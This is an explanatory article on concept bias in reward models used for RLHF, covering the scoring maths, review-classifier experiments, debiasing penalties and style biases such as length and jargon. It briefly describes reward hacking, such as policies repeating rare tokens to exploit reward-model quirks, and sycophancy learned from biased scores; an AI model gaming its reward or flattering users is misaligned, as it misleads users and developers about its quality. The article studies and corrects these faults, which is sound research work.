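# Concept bias in reward models and the values language models are trained toward

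## How a reward model sets the training target, and what concept bias is

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number rating how good the answer is. Companies that build chat assistants train reward models on human judgements about which of two answers is better, then train the assistant to produce answers that score highly. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and it became widely known with the release of ChatGPT.

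A reward model's score can also depend on things that nobody meant to reward. Researchers have found reward models that score an answer higher because it is long, agrees with the user or mentions a certain topic. Concept bias is a fault of this kind, in which mentioning an idea changes the score without changing the quality of the answer. Training then amplifies the fault, and a small bias in the scores can become a conspicuous habit in the finished assistant.

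### From paired judgements to a score

Reward models are typically trained on preference pairs, each made up of two answers to one prompt, one marked chosen and the other rejected. People often find it easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one, as Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) note in *Direct Preference Optimization*. According to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), OpenAI's InstructGPT used 33,000 prompts with compared answers, while the open model Tülu 3 used about a million pairs.

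Turning verdicts into scores takes an assumption about how the two are related. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. It gives every item a hidden positive strength, and the chance that A beats B is A's strength divided by the sum of both strengths. If we write each strength as the exponential of a score r, this becomes

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B)) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)).

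Two responses with the same score are equally likely to be preferred. With a gap of 1, the higher-scoring response has a 73 per cent chance of being preferred, and with a gap of 3 it has a 95 per cent chance. These predictions depend only on the gap, so adding 100 to every score doesn't change them, and a single score has no meaning on its own.

To build the reward model, developers usually take a language model that can already follow instructions and attach a small layer that converts its internal state at the last token (the last word fragment of the text) into one number. Training then minimises, on average over all pairs, the loss

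L = −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)),

where x is the prompt. Scoring the chosen answer 3 points above the rejected one costs about 0.05. The same gap in the wrong direction costs about 3.05, and the training algorithm adjusts the network to avoid such mistakes. The word "quality" appears nowhere in this formula. The loss depends only on which answer the annotator picked, so any feature that helps to predict the pick will lower it, whether or not the annotator had that feature in mind.

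### From the score to a trained policy

The language model under training is called the policy. It generates answers to a stream of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifts the policy's parameters so that high-scoring answers become more probable. Left to itself this process would drift towards odd texts on which the reward model's scores are unreliable. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the reference model, which is a frozen copy of the policy as it stood at the start. The objective is to maximise

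E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where E is the average over the policy's own answers y, π is the policy and π_ref the reference model. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far apart the two are. It is the average of log(π/π_ref) over the policy's answers: zero when the two models behave identically, and large when the policy often gives answers that the reference model would almost never give. The number β sets the price of moving away, so a larger β keeps the policy closer to its starting point.

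This problem has an exact solution, which Rafailov and colleagues credit to several earlier works:

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

For each prompt, Z(x) is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. To show that π* is the optimum, we move the reward inside the logarithm of the KL term, which turns the objective for a given prompt into β log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π*). The policy doesn't affect the first term, and the second is never positive and reaches zero only when π equals π*. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) treats the formula as a belief update, with the reference model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. On that view, training changes how often each of the reference model's answers appears, rather than searching for the single best answer.

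Here β multiplies the penalty, so it divides the reward in the solution. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, instead weight the penalty by 1/β, which gives exp(β · r), so a large β in their formulas means a loose constraint.

### A worked example

Suppose exactly one answer in each preference pair mentions a concept, such as gardening. Annotators chose the gardening answer in 80 per cent of the pairs, and nothing else about the answers predicts the choice. If Δ is the score of the gardening answer minus the score of the other answer, the average loss is −0.8 log σ(Δ) − 0.2 log σ(−Δ). The loss is lowest when the predicted probability matches the observed frequency, so σ(Δ) = 0.8 and Δ = ln(0.8/0.2) = ln 4, or about 1.39.

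Now train a policy against these scores with β = 0.5. Relative to other answers, those that mention gardening gain a factor of exp(1.39/0.5), which is 4 squared, or 16. If the reference model brings up gardening in 10 per cent of its answers, the odds start at 1 to 9 and end at 16 to 9. The concept now appears in 64 per cent of answers. The result depends heavily on β:

| β | Factor on the odds | Share of answers with the concept (10% before) |
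|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 31% |
| 0.5 | 16 | 64% |
| 0.25 | 256 | 97% |
| 0.1 | about 1 million | over 99.9% |

The starting rate matters too, because training multiplies it. At β = 0.5, a concept that the reference model produces once in 100,000 answers would rise only to about once in 6,000, and a user would probably never notice it.

In real data, quality also matters. Suppose the score is the sum of a quality part and the gardening bonus. A worse answer that mentions gardening will then outscore a better one that doesn't if annotators judging on quality alone would pick the better one less than 80 per cent of the time, which is true of many real comparisons.

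All these figures describe the ideal optimum, π*. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) formally describes training as reducing the divergence between the actual policy and π*, which produces only an approximation of it. A run ends after a limited number of updates, and the reward model will not have fitted the gap exactly either. The calculation therefore indicates the direction of the effect and its rough size.

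Dropping the reward model does not help either. Rafailov and colleagues showed that developers can train the policy directly on preference pairs. In their method, direct preference optimization, the policy's own probabilities define an implicit reward, β · log(π/π_ref). Fitting this reward to the gardening pairs also gives a gap of ln 4, and the odds again rise by a factor of 16.

### What counts as concept bias

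A concept here is an idea that many different wordings can express, such as food, agreement, family, or a demographic group. Intended content means the qualities that the designers wanted the score to measure, such as correctness or helpfulness. Concept bias is a change in score caused by a concept's presence while the intended content stays the same. The reward model learns this bias from a spurious correlation, which is a link in the training data between a feature and the label that does not reflect what the label is supposed to measure.

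The term comes from research on text classifiers for reviews. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) uses it fairly narrowly, for unintended shortcuts in prediction, and lists it beside length bias, sycophancy (agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy) and discrimination. The broader definition covers most of that list, since agreement and group membership are also ideas that a text can express in many ways. Length fits less well because it is more a measurable property than an idea, but it affects the scores by the same mechanism.

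Label noise, the random error that comes from tired or careless annotators, is one of three phenomena that are easy to confuse with concept bias. Noise pulls score gaps towards zero without favouring any topic. If a better answer would win 90 per cent of careful comparisons and a fifth of the labels flip at random, it wins 74 per cent, and the fitted gap falls from 2.2 to about 1.0, but the better answer still scores higher. Noise also averages out over many pairs. In *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models*, Sodhi, Li and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI searched for written grading criteria that would reproduce a reward model's verdicts. For comparison, they fitted criteria directly to the raw human labels. The criteria fitted to the reward model's labels reached about 76 per cent accuracy on held-out data, against about 64 per cent for those fitted to the human labels, and the researchers suggest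 that the reward model had smoothed over the noise. Such smoothing would not reduce the gardening bonus, because the annotators' choices all lean the same way.

In aggregate data, a legitimate preference can look the same as a bias. People may choose longer answers because those answers contain more of what they asked for, in which case a reward model that scores them higher is working correctly. A correlation between length and reward is therefore not enough to show bias. Researchers also need to test whether the score still rises when the extra words add nothing.

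Concept bias also differs from reward hacking, in which a policy obtains high reward by exploiting errors in the reward, without doing what the designers intended. Concept bias is a property of the reward model, so researchers can measure it on a fixed set of texts before training a policy. A biased reward model need not lead to reward hacking, since β may be large or the concept may be too rare in the reference model's answers for training to find. Reward hacking can also exploit errors that don't involve a concept. Lambert mentions policies that repeated rare tokens because a quirk of the reward model gave those tokens high scores.

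Developers' standard check for reward hacking can miss concept bias. In an experiment that Lambert recounts, Bai and colleagues (2022) split a preference dataset in half, built a reward model from each half and trained a policy against only one of them. After about 150,000 training samples, further gains on that reward model stopped carrying over to the other. This method exposes errors peculiar to one half of the data. If annotators favoured gardening throughout the dataset, both scores would keep rising together and the check would not detect the bias.

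"Values" here means stable tendencies in a model's outputs and preferences. For example, Christian and colleagues measure a reward model's values by how highly it ranks words such as "love" and "freedom" as answers to questions about the greatest thing ever. The term does not imply that a model has feelings or convictions.

### Counterfactual invariance and the judgement behind it

One way to test for concept bias is to change the concept, hold everything else fixed and see whether the score changes. Wang and colleagues state this formally. Let Z be a feature that should be irrelevant, and let T(z) be the prompt and answer as they would have been if Z had taken the value z. A reward model r is counterfactually invariant to Z if r(T(z)) = r(T(z′)) for every pair of values z and z′. In the gardening example the two scores differ by 1.39, so the reward model fails the test.

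This test is hard to carry out. Wang and colleagues note, for example, that one can't easily shorten an answer from length 100 to length 50 without changing anything else. Researchers instead use edited pairs that differ in little else, or check statistical conditions that an invariant model would have to meet.

The formula also leaves Z open, so somebody has to decide beforehand which features should not affect the score, and the right choice depends on what the user asks. A user's nationality should not affect the score of a solution to an algebra problem, but it may matter for advice about visas. Agreement is harder to classify because, if the user is right, agreeing is part of a correct answer. A reward model that was always invariant to agreement would be useless for judging correctness. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this in a footnote, where they explain that the "true" causal relationship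 in their method means what the user believes to be true. Testing for counterfactual invariance can show that a score depends on a feature, but people have to decide before the test whether that dependence would be a bias.

Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) faced the same problem in *From Constitutions to Control* when they wrote criteria for grading answers. A model may agree with a user on the merits, and an unfavourable assessment of a job candidate may be based on qualifications. Their grader therefore compares the original answer with new answers to the prompt with the user's opinion or the demographic details removed, and scores how much the substance changes.

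### How a bias gets into the score

The most direct cause of concept bias is unbalanced data. If answers with some feature are chosen more often than rejected, for whatever reason, training teaches the network to use that feature. Wang and colleagues built such a dataset on purpose, placing the sentence "Yes, you are right." at the start of the chosen answer with 80 per cent probability and the rejected answer with 20 per cent probability. They also argue that more data would not remove such a bias, and the worked example supports this, since a thousand gardening pairs and a million gardening pairs both give a gap of 1.39. Changing the composition of the data would help, which is why some developers balance their datasets.

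Annotators' own tastes can also bias a reward model, even when the data is perfectly balanced, if they favour something the designers do not want. Sodhi and colleagues compared reward models trained on two populations, one similar to ordinary ChatGPT users and the other experts who knew OpenAI's policies better. The criteria they recovered for the ordinary users favoured a confident tone, acceptance of the user's premise and concrete output, even with small inaccuracies. Those for the experts favoured direct answers, factual discipline and short refusals. Neither group was making mistakes in the ordinary sense, but human preferences, as Sodhi and colleagues put it, "are not automatically human intent". The two groups had also judged different prompts and answers, so taste may not explain the whole difference between them.

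A reward model can also inherit a bias from its base model, the language model it is initialised from. Christian and colleagues found differences between reward models that persisted even when the preference data and training procedure were identical.

The last route is the wording of a rubric, a list of criteria for judging answers to a given prompt. Developers increasingly give rubrics to a language model that acts as judge. A loosely worded criterion can reward a concept by accident. Lambert reprints the judge's instructions from MT-Bench, a well-known test for chat models. The judge must ignore the length of the answers but consider their "depth" and "level of detail", both of which usually come with length. Gaebler and colleagues also warn that any behaviour their rubric omits may become a proxy through which training raises the score.

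### Which rewards developers use in 2026

Trained reward models remain common. Sodhi and colleagues call them the predominant mechanism in RLHF and say they can pick up labelling artefacts from large, noisy datasets. Concept bias can enter these models directly by every route except rubric wording, and because they output only a single number, the bias isn't visible in the output.

Language-model judges with rubrics are the main alternative for questions that have no checkable answer. Their advantage is that people can inspect their criteria, but many still depend on preference labels. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes a system in which one model writes the rubric and another judges by it, and training rewards both when the verdict matches the preference dataset. On the gardening pairs, a criterion that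 happened to favour gardening would earn them more reward, so the correlation could enter through the text of the rubric.

Gaebler and colleagues give evidence on both sides. They derived a rubric from the constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models, had language models rank answers according to that constitution, and fitted a weight for each criterion to the rankings. With Google's Gemma 3 12B as the judge, the weight on sycophancy was positive, although the constitution discourages sycophancy. The weight was close to zero with Qwen3 14B and negative with GPT-OSS 20B, so the bias depended on the judge. Because the weight was visible, they could reverse it. In another experiment, they planted gender bias in the preference labels. Ordinary reward models passed it on to the trained policies, while rubric-based rewards mostly did not. Their rubric had a criterion for treating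 people differently by gender but none for favoring a specific gender, so the fitted reward could barely represent the stereotype.

Automatic checks are the third kind of reward. A program compares the final answer to a mathematics problem with the known solution, or runs the policy's code against a set of tests. The result is the same whether or not the answer mentions gardening, so the check cannot directly carry a concept bias, though a faulty test can still lead to reward hacking. Tone, tact and helpfulness have no answer key, so developers commonly combine automatic checks with the other kinds of reward. DeepSeek trained R1, a reasoning model, at large scale on checkable problems, then added preference-trained reward models for general behaviour in a final stage.

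Lambert describes a further step in the newest recipes, in which several developers, including Xiaomi and Nvidia, train specialist models with rewards suited to each field and then train a single model to imitate them all. That final stage may use no reward model, but the combined model could still pick up a habit that a specialist learned from a biased reward. It is hard for outsiders to tell how often this happens, because the developers of the most complex models have not published full details of their training.

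## Restaurant and film reviews: when a topic predicts the label

The research on text classifiers that gave concept bias its name used reviews of restaurants, films and shoes. Each review comes with a rating that shows whether the writer was pleased. If most of the training reviews that mention food are positive, a classifier can lower its error by treating any mention of food as evidence that the review is positive. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Explore Spurious Correlations at the Concept Level in Language Models*, give the example of a diner who calls a Thai steak "overdressed and underwhelming". The training examples praise burgers and salsa and never mention Thai steak, but the classifier labels the complaint positive because steak is also food.

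The shortcut extends to new words because language models represent each word as a list of numbers, called an embedding, and words with related meanings have similar embeddings. Zhou and colleagues took the words most strongly associated with size, colour and style in Amazon shoe reviews and fed them to a classifier trained on those reviews. The embeddings clustered by concept. A classifier that has learned to connect "burger" with a positive label will therefore tend to treat "steak" the same way.

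### Measuring the shortcut

To measure this effect, Zhou and colleagues introduced a quantity called Bias@C, where C stands for the concept. With two classes, it uses the classifier's accuracy on four groups of reviews: positive and negative ones, with and without the concept. Let Δ₁ be the accuracy on positive reviews that mention the concept minus the accuracy on positive reviews that don't, and let Δ₀ be the same difference for negative reviews. Then

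Bias@C = Δ₁ − Δ₀.

If the concept makes no difference to the classifier, Δ₁ and Δ₀ are both zero. A shortcut from food to "positive" raises accuracy on positive food reviews and lowers it on negative ones, so Δ₁ goes up, Δ₀ goes down, and subtracting Δ₀ from Δ₁ adds the two effects. If food reviews are harder to classify whatever their sentiment, both terms fall by the same amount and Bias@C stays at zero.

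Accuracy on negative reviews equals one minus the share that the classifier wrongly labels positive. Substituting this into Δ₀ turns the formula's subtraction into a sum. The formula then adds the increase in the share of reviews labelled positive when the concept is present, measured among positive reviews, to the corresponding increase among negative reviews. A Bias@C above zero means that the classifier leans towards "positive" when the concept is present, and a value below zero means that it leans towards "negative".

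Some invented accuracies show why an average can hide this:

| | Mentions food | Doesn't mention food |
|---|---|---|
| Positive reviews | 98% | 90% |
| Negative reviews | 82% | 90% |
| Average | 90% | 90% |

The average accuracy is the same in both columns, but Δ₁ is 8 points and Δ₀ is −8, so Bias@C is 16. The classifier misclassifies 18 per cent of negative reviews that mention food and only 10 per cent of those that don't. A similar bias appeared in real data, where one classifier of IMDB film reviews had a Bias@C of 12.07 for the concept "music", although its accuracy with and without the concept differed by less than 3 points.

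Bias@C has two weaknesses. It compares different reviews rather than counterfactual pairs, so a non-zero value can have a cause other than concept bias. For instance, negative film reviews that mention music might be milder than other negative reviews, and therefore easier to mistake for praise. A classifier that guesses at random also has a Bias@C of zero, so the value is hard to interpret without the classifier's accuracy.

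### Biased training sets and three remedies

A stronger test is to change the training data and see whether Bias@C changes too. To identify the concepts in each text, Zhou and colleagues first had GPT-3.5, the model then behind ChatGPT, label every text twice, and kept only the labels that agreed. On restaurant reviews that already had human labels for "service", GPT-3.5 matched them 90.4 per cent of the time, close to the 92.9 per cent average agreement among five human annotators. They then built a biased training set for each concept by deleting the minority class among the texts that mentioned it. For food in Yelp reviews, they deleted every negative review that mentioned food.

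Bias@C mostly moved in the direction of the planted imbalance. With DistilBERT, a small language model, the value for food in OpenTable restaurant reviews rose from −0.71 to 14.94. For service in Yelp, where the biased set kept only the negative reviews that mentioned it, the value fell from 2.44 to −3.85. The largest change was for "history" in a small set of yes/no questions, where the value rose from 5.21 to 50.63. An exception was music in IMDB, where the value fell from 12.07 to 8.25. Across the review datasets, average accuracy dropped from 79.38 to 74.31 per cent on texts with the concept, and from 78.08 to 76.56 per cent on texts without it.

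The shortcut can also arise without training. When Zhou and colleagues prompted GPT-3.5 with eight example reviews that tied the concept to one label, Bias@C usually shifted in that direction, though by less than after training. Balancing the examples did not remove the bias, which was still 11.58 for style in shoe reviews.

They then tried to reduce DistilBERT's bias on the original datasets for the eight concepts with a Bias@C above 1. The mean absolute Bias@C for these concepts was initially 4.90. Downsampling, which deletes majority-class reviews until the labels balance for the concept, lowered it to 3.43, but the loss of data reduced accuracy for about half of the concepts. They also used GPT-3.5 to insert the concept into reviews that didn't mention it, while preserving the sentiment. For example, GPT-3.5 added a sentence about the limited choice at a zoo's café to a complaint about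 the zoo. Training on these counterfactuals lowered the mean to 2.74, and accuracy on texts with the concept rose slightly.

The third remedy, masking, hides the ten words most strongly associated with each concept. It left much of the bias in place. The eight values average about 4.4, and for colour in shoe reviews the bias rose from 1.38 to 5.94. We would expect this if the classifier has learned a concept, because reviewers can use far more than ten different words to describe colour. The evidence from the larger LLaMA-2 7B is less clear. Over ten concepts, masking did almost as well as generated counterfactuals, lowering the average bias from about 4.2 to 3.0, compared with 2.9 for the counterfactuals. For music, the counterfactuals made the bias worse.

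DistilBERT, LLaMA-2 and GPT-3.5 are now old models, and we can infer little about the models of 2026 from the size of their biases. The bias measure and the method for creating biased data stayed in use longer because researchers at Meta and the University of Chicago soon applied both to reward models.

### The same reviews as preference pairs

Wang and colleagues built preference pairs from Yelp, IMDB and Amazon reviews, using the concept labels from the earlier study. Each prompt asked the model to classify a review as negative or positive, with the correct label as the chosen answer and the wrong label as the rejected one. To plant a bias, they filtered the data so that all positive reviews contained a particular concept, such as food in the Yelp set.

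The researchers fine-tuned the base model Llama-3 8B on the chosen answers and started both the reward models and the policies from the result. They then trained a policy against each reward model with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. They report accuracies and Bias@C values for these final policies, so the results show how much of each reward model's bias carried over to the policy.

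Here the concept is in the prompt, which both answers in a pair share. A bonus for food alone would raise both scores equally and cancel out of the loss, but the reward model can learn to link food in the review with the answer "positive". This bias can only make the policy give the wrong label more often, whereas in the gardening example training made the policy mention the concept more often.

### A penalty on differences between groups

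Counterfactual invariance is hard to test directly, so Wang and colleagues instead require the reward model's scores to have the same distribution for texts with the concept as for texts without it, a condition that an invariant model should meet. They call the resulting model a causal reward model.

In each round of training, the method sorts the prompts and answers by whether the concept is present, which gives two sets of scores. It then measures how far apart the sets are using the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). Each function in a family of smooth functions is averaged over each set, and MMD is the largest difference between the two averages for any function in the family. If the family contained only the score itself, MMD would compare the two means. A richer family also detects differences in spread and shape.

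In practice nobody has to search through the functions. A formula called a kernel, k(a, b), rates the similarity of two scores, and the squared MMD is

MMD² = (average k within group 1) + (average k within group 2) − 2 · (average k across the groups).

One possible kernel is k(a, b) = exp(−(a − b)²/2), which equals 1 for identical scores and shrinks as they move apart. If every text with the concept scores 1.39, the bonus from the gardening example, and every other text scores 0, then similarity is 1 within each group and 0.38 across the groups, so MMD² is 1 + 1 − 2 × 0.38 = 1.24. MMD² falls to zero when the two distributions match.

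Training then minimises the ordinary preference loss plus λ times this discrepancy, so a larger λ puts more weight on making the distributions equal. For a feature with many values, such as length, the method sorts texts into bins and sums the discrepancies between all pairs of bins.

The penalty has two forms. The unconditional form pools chosen and rejected answers before comparing the groups. The conditional form compares the groups separately among chosen answers and among rejected answers.

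In the planted agreement data, "Yes, you are right." opens the correct answer 80 per cent of the time and the wrong one otherwise. An ideal reward model would ignore the phrase and give every correct answer +1 and every wrong one −1. Its scores would still average 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 for answers with the phrase and −0.6 for answers without it. Because of this gap, the unconditional penalty would push the model away from the right scores. The conditional penalty is zero, because all chosen answers score +1 and all rejected ones −1, with or without the phrase.

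On the reviews, the unconditional form can fail in the opposite way, by missing a shortcut. Suppose a reward model gives +1 to "positive" and −1 to "negative" when a review mentions food, and reverses the scores when it doesn't. Every review then contributes one +1 and one −1, so the pooled distributions match and the unconditional penalty is zero. The conditional penalty detects the shortcut as long as the training set contains some negative reviews that mention food, because the correct answers to those reviews score −1 while the correct answers to reviews without food score +1.

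### What the penalty achieved

The table gives Bias@C for the policies trained against each reward model, and their accuracy on reviews that mention the concept.

| Concept | Bias@C: ordinary | Bias@C: unconditional | Bias@C: conditional | Accuracy: ordinary | Accuracy: unconditional | Accuracy: conditional |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp: price | 18.88 | 6.86 | 0.52 | 71% | 98% | 99% |
| Yelp: service | −15.54 | −3.56 | −0.61 | 71% | 97% | 98% |
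| Yelp: food | 7.31 | −0.86 | 0.71 | 67% | 98% | 99% |
| IMDB: music | 13.49 | 9.52 | 2.86 | 74% | 88% | 56% |
| IMDB: acting | −20.94 | −13.24 | −7.68 | 72% | 86% | 61% |
| IMDB: comedy | 20.09 | 12.41 | 7.99 | 76% | 89% | 56% |
| Amazon: size | −4.05 | −1.58 | −2.37 | 54% | 53% | 86% |
| Amazon: colour | 15.48 | 3.93 | 2.45 | 72% | 70% | 81% |
| Amazon: style | −10.16 | −1.49 | −0.70 | 74% | 72% | 81% |

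Both forms of the penalty reduced the bias for all nine concepts. The mean absolute bias fell from 14.0 to 5.9 with the unconditional penalty and to 2.9 with the conditional one, which did better on every concept except size. This ranking agrees with the calculations above, but they do not explain why the unconditional form helped as much as it did. One possible reason is that the penalty acted on the network's internal representation of the text, which holds more information than the score. Wang and colleagues first describe it that way, although their final formula applies it to the score.

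The same study tested three other biases, including agreement with the user. For each test prompt in the agreement experiment, the researchers sampled 50 answers. All 50 contained "Yes, you are right" for 92.67 per cent of prompts with the ordinary reward model, 62.64 per cent with the unconditional penalty and 19.78 per cent with the conditional one. But the prompt template has the user suggest the correct answer, so the phrase was true. The penalty can therefore suppress a planted phrase, but the experiment does not show whether the policy would stop agreeing with users who are wrong.

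Policies trained with the penalty balanced win rate and length better than policies trained with an ordinary reward model and an explicit penalty for long answers. For discrimination, the researchers used about 35,000 conversations that mentioned age, gender or race, and measured how much these attributes shifted yes/no decisions about people. The average effect fell from 0.121 to 0.084 with the conditional penalty and to 0.058 with the unconditional one. But when only a name hinted at a person's gender, the effect of gender rose from 0.181 to 0.264 with the conditional penalty.

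### How far the results support the claim

On IMDB, the conditional penalty cut the bias, but the policy's accuracy, with and without the concept, was only about 55 to 69 per cent, compared with 70 to 78 per cent for the ordinary policy. Guessing would score about 50 per cent and would also lower Bias@C. Replacing 76 per cent of the ordinary policy's answers with coin flips would reduce its accuracy on reviews that mention music to about 56 per cent and its Bias@C to about 3.2. The conditional policy had 56 per cent and 2.86. This doesn't prove that the policy was guessing, and its accuracy on reviews without music was higher than the calculation predicts. But the lower Bias@C on IMDB is weak evidence that the policy had learned to judge sentiment without the shortcut. The results for the unconditional penalty are more convincing on these reviews, since accuracy rose to between 85 and 90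 per cent while the bias fell by roughly a third.

On Yelp the conditional policy became both less biased and far more accurate, so guessing can't explain the result. The comparison is doubtful, though, because the ordinary policy classified only 59 to 79 per cent of Yelp reviews correctly. Zhou and colleagues had trained the much smaller DistilBERT on their own biased Yelp data and measured accuracies above 90 per cent. Their LLaMA-2 classifier, trained without a penalty, reached about 98 to 99 per cent, with a Bias@C between 0.78 and 2.64. The set-ups differ in how they filter the data and train the model, so the contrast is only suggestive, but an 8-billion-parameter model that has already been shown the correct labels should classify Yelp reviews more accurately than the ordinary policy did. Wang and colleagues give no accuracy for the model before PPO, so the ordinary run may have gone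 badly, and the penalty may have helped by stabilising training as well as by removing a shortcut.

Something besides the planted link between food and positive reviews must have contributed to the biases in the ordinary policy. If that link were the main cause, food should show the strongest bias of the Yelp concepts, but it shows the weakest. Acting and style have negative bias values, although Zhou and colleagues found more positive than negative reviews for both.

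Even with a stronger baseline, the experiment would cover a narrow task, in which the policy chooses between two answers and one is right. In open conversation, a concept can appear anywhere in an answer, quality comes in degrees, and the policy can bring up the concept whenever doing so raises its reward. The method also needs a label for the concept on every training text, so someone must suspect that a concept, such as food, is causing bias before the penalty can be applied.

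The penalty can equalize the score distributions without making the scores invariant. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this, calling independence "merely a necessary condition". Suppose half of all texts score +1 and half −1, and mentioning food flips the sign of each score. The distributions with and without food are then identical, even though adding food changes every score by 2 points.

Independence is also necessary only under the assumption, built into the method's causal diagram, that the concept is statistically independent of the part of the text it doesn't influence. The agreement data violates this assumption because the phrase usually accompanies correct answers without making them correct. Such links are common in ordinary data. If restaurants that people write about for their food really are better, an accurate scorer should give them higher scores on average, and a penalty that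 equalizes the averages would remove real information along with the shortcut.

### Separating the spurious part of a text

In *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025) try to remove the spurious information before the reward model processes the text. They assume that every text arises from hidden variables, only some of which depend on the concept. If a method can recover the variables that don't, a reward model that uses only those will ignore the concept.

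Their first theorem covers the case where researchers have a label for the concept. It assumes that the hidden variables determine the text through an invertible function, so different settings never produce the same text. It also assumes that the concept's influence is rich enough that any event involving the spurious variables has a different probability under at least two values of the label. Under these assumptions, a model that matches the true distribution of texts and labels recovers a re-encoded form of the non-spurious variables that keeps all their information and contains none from the spurious ones. But the definition of "non-spurious" excludes any quality that happens to correlate with the concept in the data, so this approach can discard real signal.

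The second theorem needs no concept label and relies instead on differences between annotators. If each annotator's reward is a linear function of some of the hidden variables, the method can recover the variables that all annotators share. These are the non-spurious ones only if every annotator uses all the non-spurious variables and no spurious variable influences every annotator. If all annotators favor gardening, the method treats gardening as part of quality. The theorem therefore doesn't help with biases that everyone shares, which are the hardest to notice.

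Ng and colleagues used concept labels in their experiments. A network built on BERT, an older language model, compresses each prompt and answer into two groups of variables, and a second network built on GPT-2 reconstructs the text from them. An extra term in the loss pushes the first group towards independence from the concept label. A small reward model then learns from that group alone. On artificial data with known hidden variables, the match between true and recovered variables was 0.83, where 1 is perfect.

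They also tested the method on Amazon shoe reviews. In the training set, positive reviews mentioned colour and negative ones mentioned size. The researchers then changed this link step by step in the test sets until it was fully reversed, and recorded the worst accuracy at any step:

| Reward model | Worst-case accuracy |
|---|---|
| Trained on the recovered non-spurious variables | 0.60 |
| Random scores | 0.49 |
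| With the MMD penalty | 0.34 |
| Ordinary | 0.31 |

The ordinary reward model did worse than chance because its shortcut predicted the wrong label once the link had reversed. The MMD penalty hardly helped, which is a reason for caution about the Yelp results, though here it was applied to a small network that took BERT embeddings as input, not to Llama-3. The new method scored highest, but 0.60 is still low for deciding whether a shoe review is positive. Its average Bias@C was 0.15, or 15 points on the percentage scale used above.

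Ng and colleagues also trained a reward model on both groups of recovered variables, including the spurious ones, and its worst-case accuracy was 0.55. Most of the improvement over the ordinary model's 0.31 therefore came from the new representation, and discarding the spurious variables added only 0.05. Discarding them did clearly reduce the bias, which was 0.42 when they stayed in. The study did not train any policies, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement would survive reinforcement learning.

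### Learning "not fruit"

In the review experiments, the researchers created the shortcut by filtering the data. A reward model can also learn a shortcut from a perfectly labelled task if the examples cover too few cases. Wu and Choudhury (2025) showed this in *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* with a puzzle where the model must find the odd one out among five foods. They drew up lists of 100 desserts, fruits, sauces, vegetables and snacks. Each puzzle contained four items from one category and one from another, and the preference data marked the outlier as the chosen answer.

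Suppose every training puzzle has four fruits and one other item. The intended rule is to pick the item that differs from the rest, but picking anything that isn't a fruit earns the same reward. On a puzzle with four vegetables and a sauce, the "not fruit" rule can't identify the sauce because all five items fit it. If the odd item is a fruit among four vegetables, the rule excludes the right answer.

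Wu and Choudhury trained Gemma 2B reward models on one category and tested them on each of the others. Average accuracy over the 20 combinations was 0.318, where chance is 0.2. They attribute the poor transfer to the "not the source category" rule. The low scores are consistent with this explanation but don't prove it, and the rule can't explain all the results. If the outlier comes equally often from each of the other categories, a model that followed only this rule would score about 0.15, slightly worse than chance, because it would always fail when the outlier came from its training category. Some reward models scored about that low, such as the one trained on fruits and tested on snacks, which scored 0.091. But the one trained on vegetables and tested on fruits scored 0.708, so it must have learned something closer to the intended rule.

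Their remedy uses unlabelled puzzles from the new category. A second output of the network, called a critic, learns to tell the embeddings of the two categories apart, while the underlying language model learns to make them indistinguishable. The reward output still trains on the labelled puzzles. If the network represents fruit and vegetable puzzles similarly, a rule about fruit should become harder to express than a rule about the odd item. Average accuracy rose to 0.559, with gains in all 20 combinations.

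This method needs examples from the setting where the reward model will be used, but nobody has to identify the shortcut beforehand. Wu and Choudhury point out that it can still fail. If the labelled puzzles contain fruits with a vegetable as the outlier, and the unlabelled ones contain vegetables with a fruit as the outlier, the network can match the fruits in one set to the vegetables in the other. The embeddings then line up perfectly, and the reward model can keep using "not fruit". They suggest using more varied unlabelled data, so that no single category can stand in for being the outlier.

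## Length, formatting, jargon and vagueness: biases of style and their removal

In the experiments on reviews and food puzzles, the researchers designed the data to make a topic the shortcut. Reward models trained on ordinary preference data also learn shortcuts from the way an answer is written. Length is the best-documented one, and policies trained against a reward model that favours length become wordy. Lists, technical vocabulary, a confident tone and vague claims can also raise scores. These features are harder to correct for than a planted topic because they often go together with quality. A numbered list, for example, may be the clearest way to give instructions.

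### Five features, tested against human judgement

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, measured five features of answers: length, structure (mainly list formatting), jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. To make counterfactual pairs, they took an answer written by GPT-4o and had a language model rewrite it to exaggerate one feature. In one example about the benefits of exercise, the jargon rewrite changes "healthy blood pressure" to "hemodynamic homeostasis". Because rewriting can also introduce other changes, such as clumsy phrasing, they had the model rewrite the exaggerated version back into a plain one and compared the two rewrites instead of using the original.

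They used 100 questions for each feature, and three people judged each pair. Skew is the share of pairs in which the reward model scores the exaggerated answer higher. Miscalibration is the share in which the reward model and the majority of people pick different answers. The target for skew is the rate at which people prefer the exaggerated answer, rather than 50 per cent, because people may have good reasons to like a feature. A reward model can match that rate and still disagree with people on every pair. If each picks the exaggerated answer in 50 of 100 pairs, but never in the same pair, miscalibration is 100 per cent.

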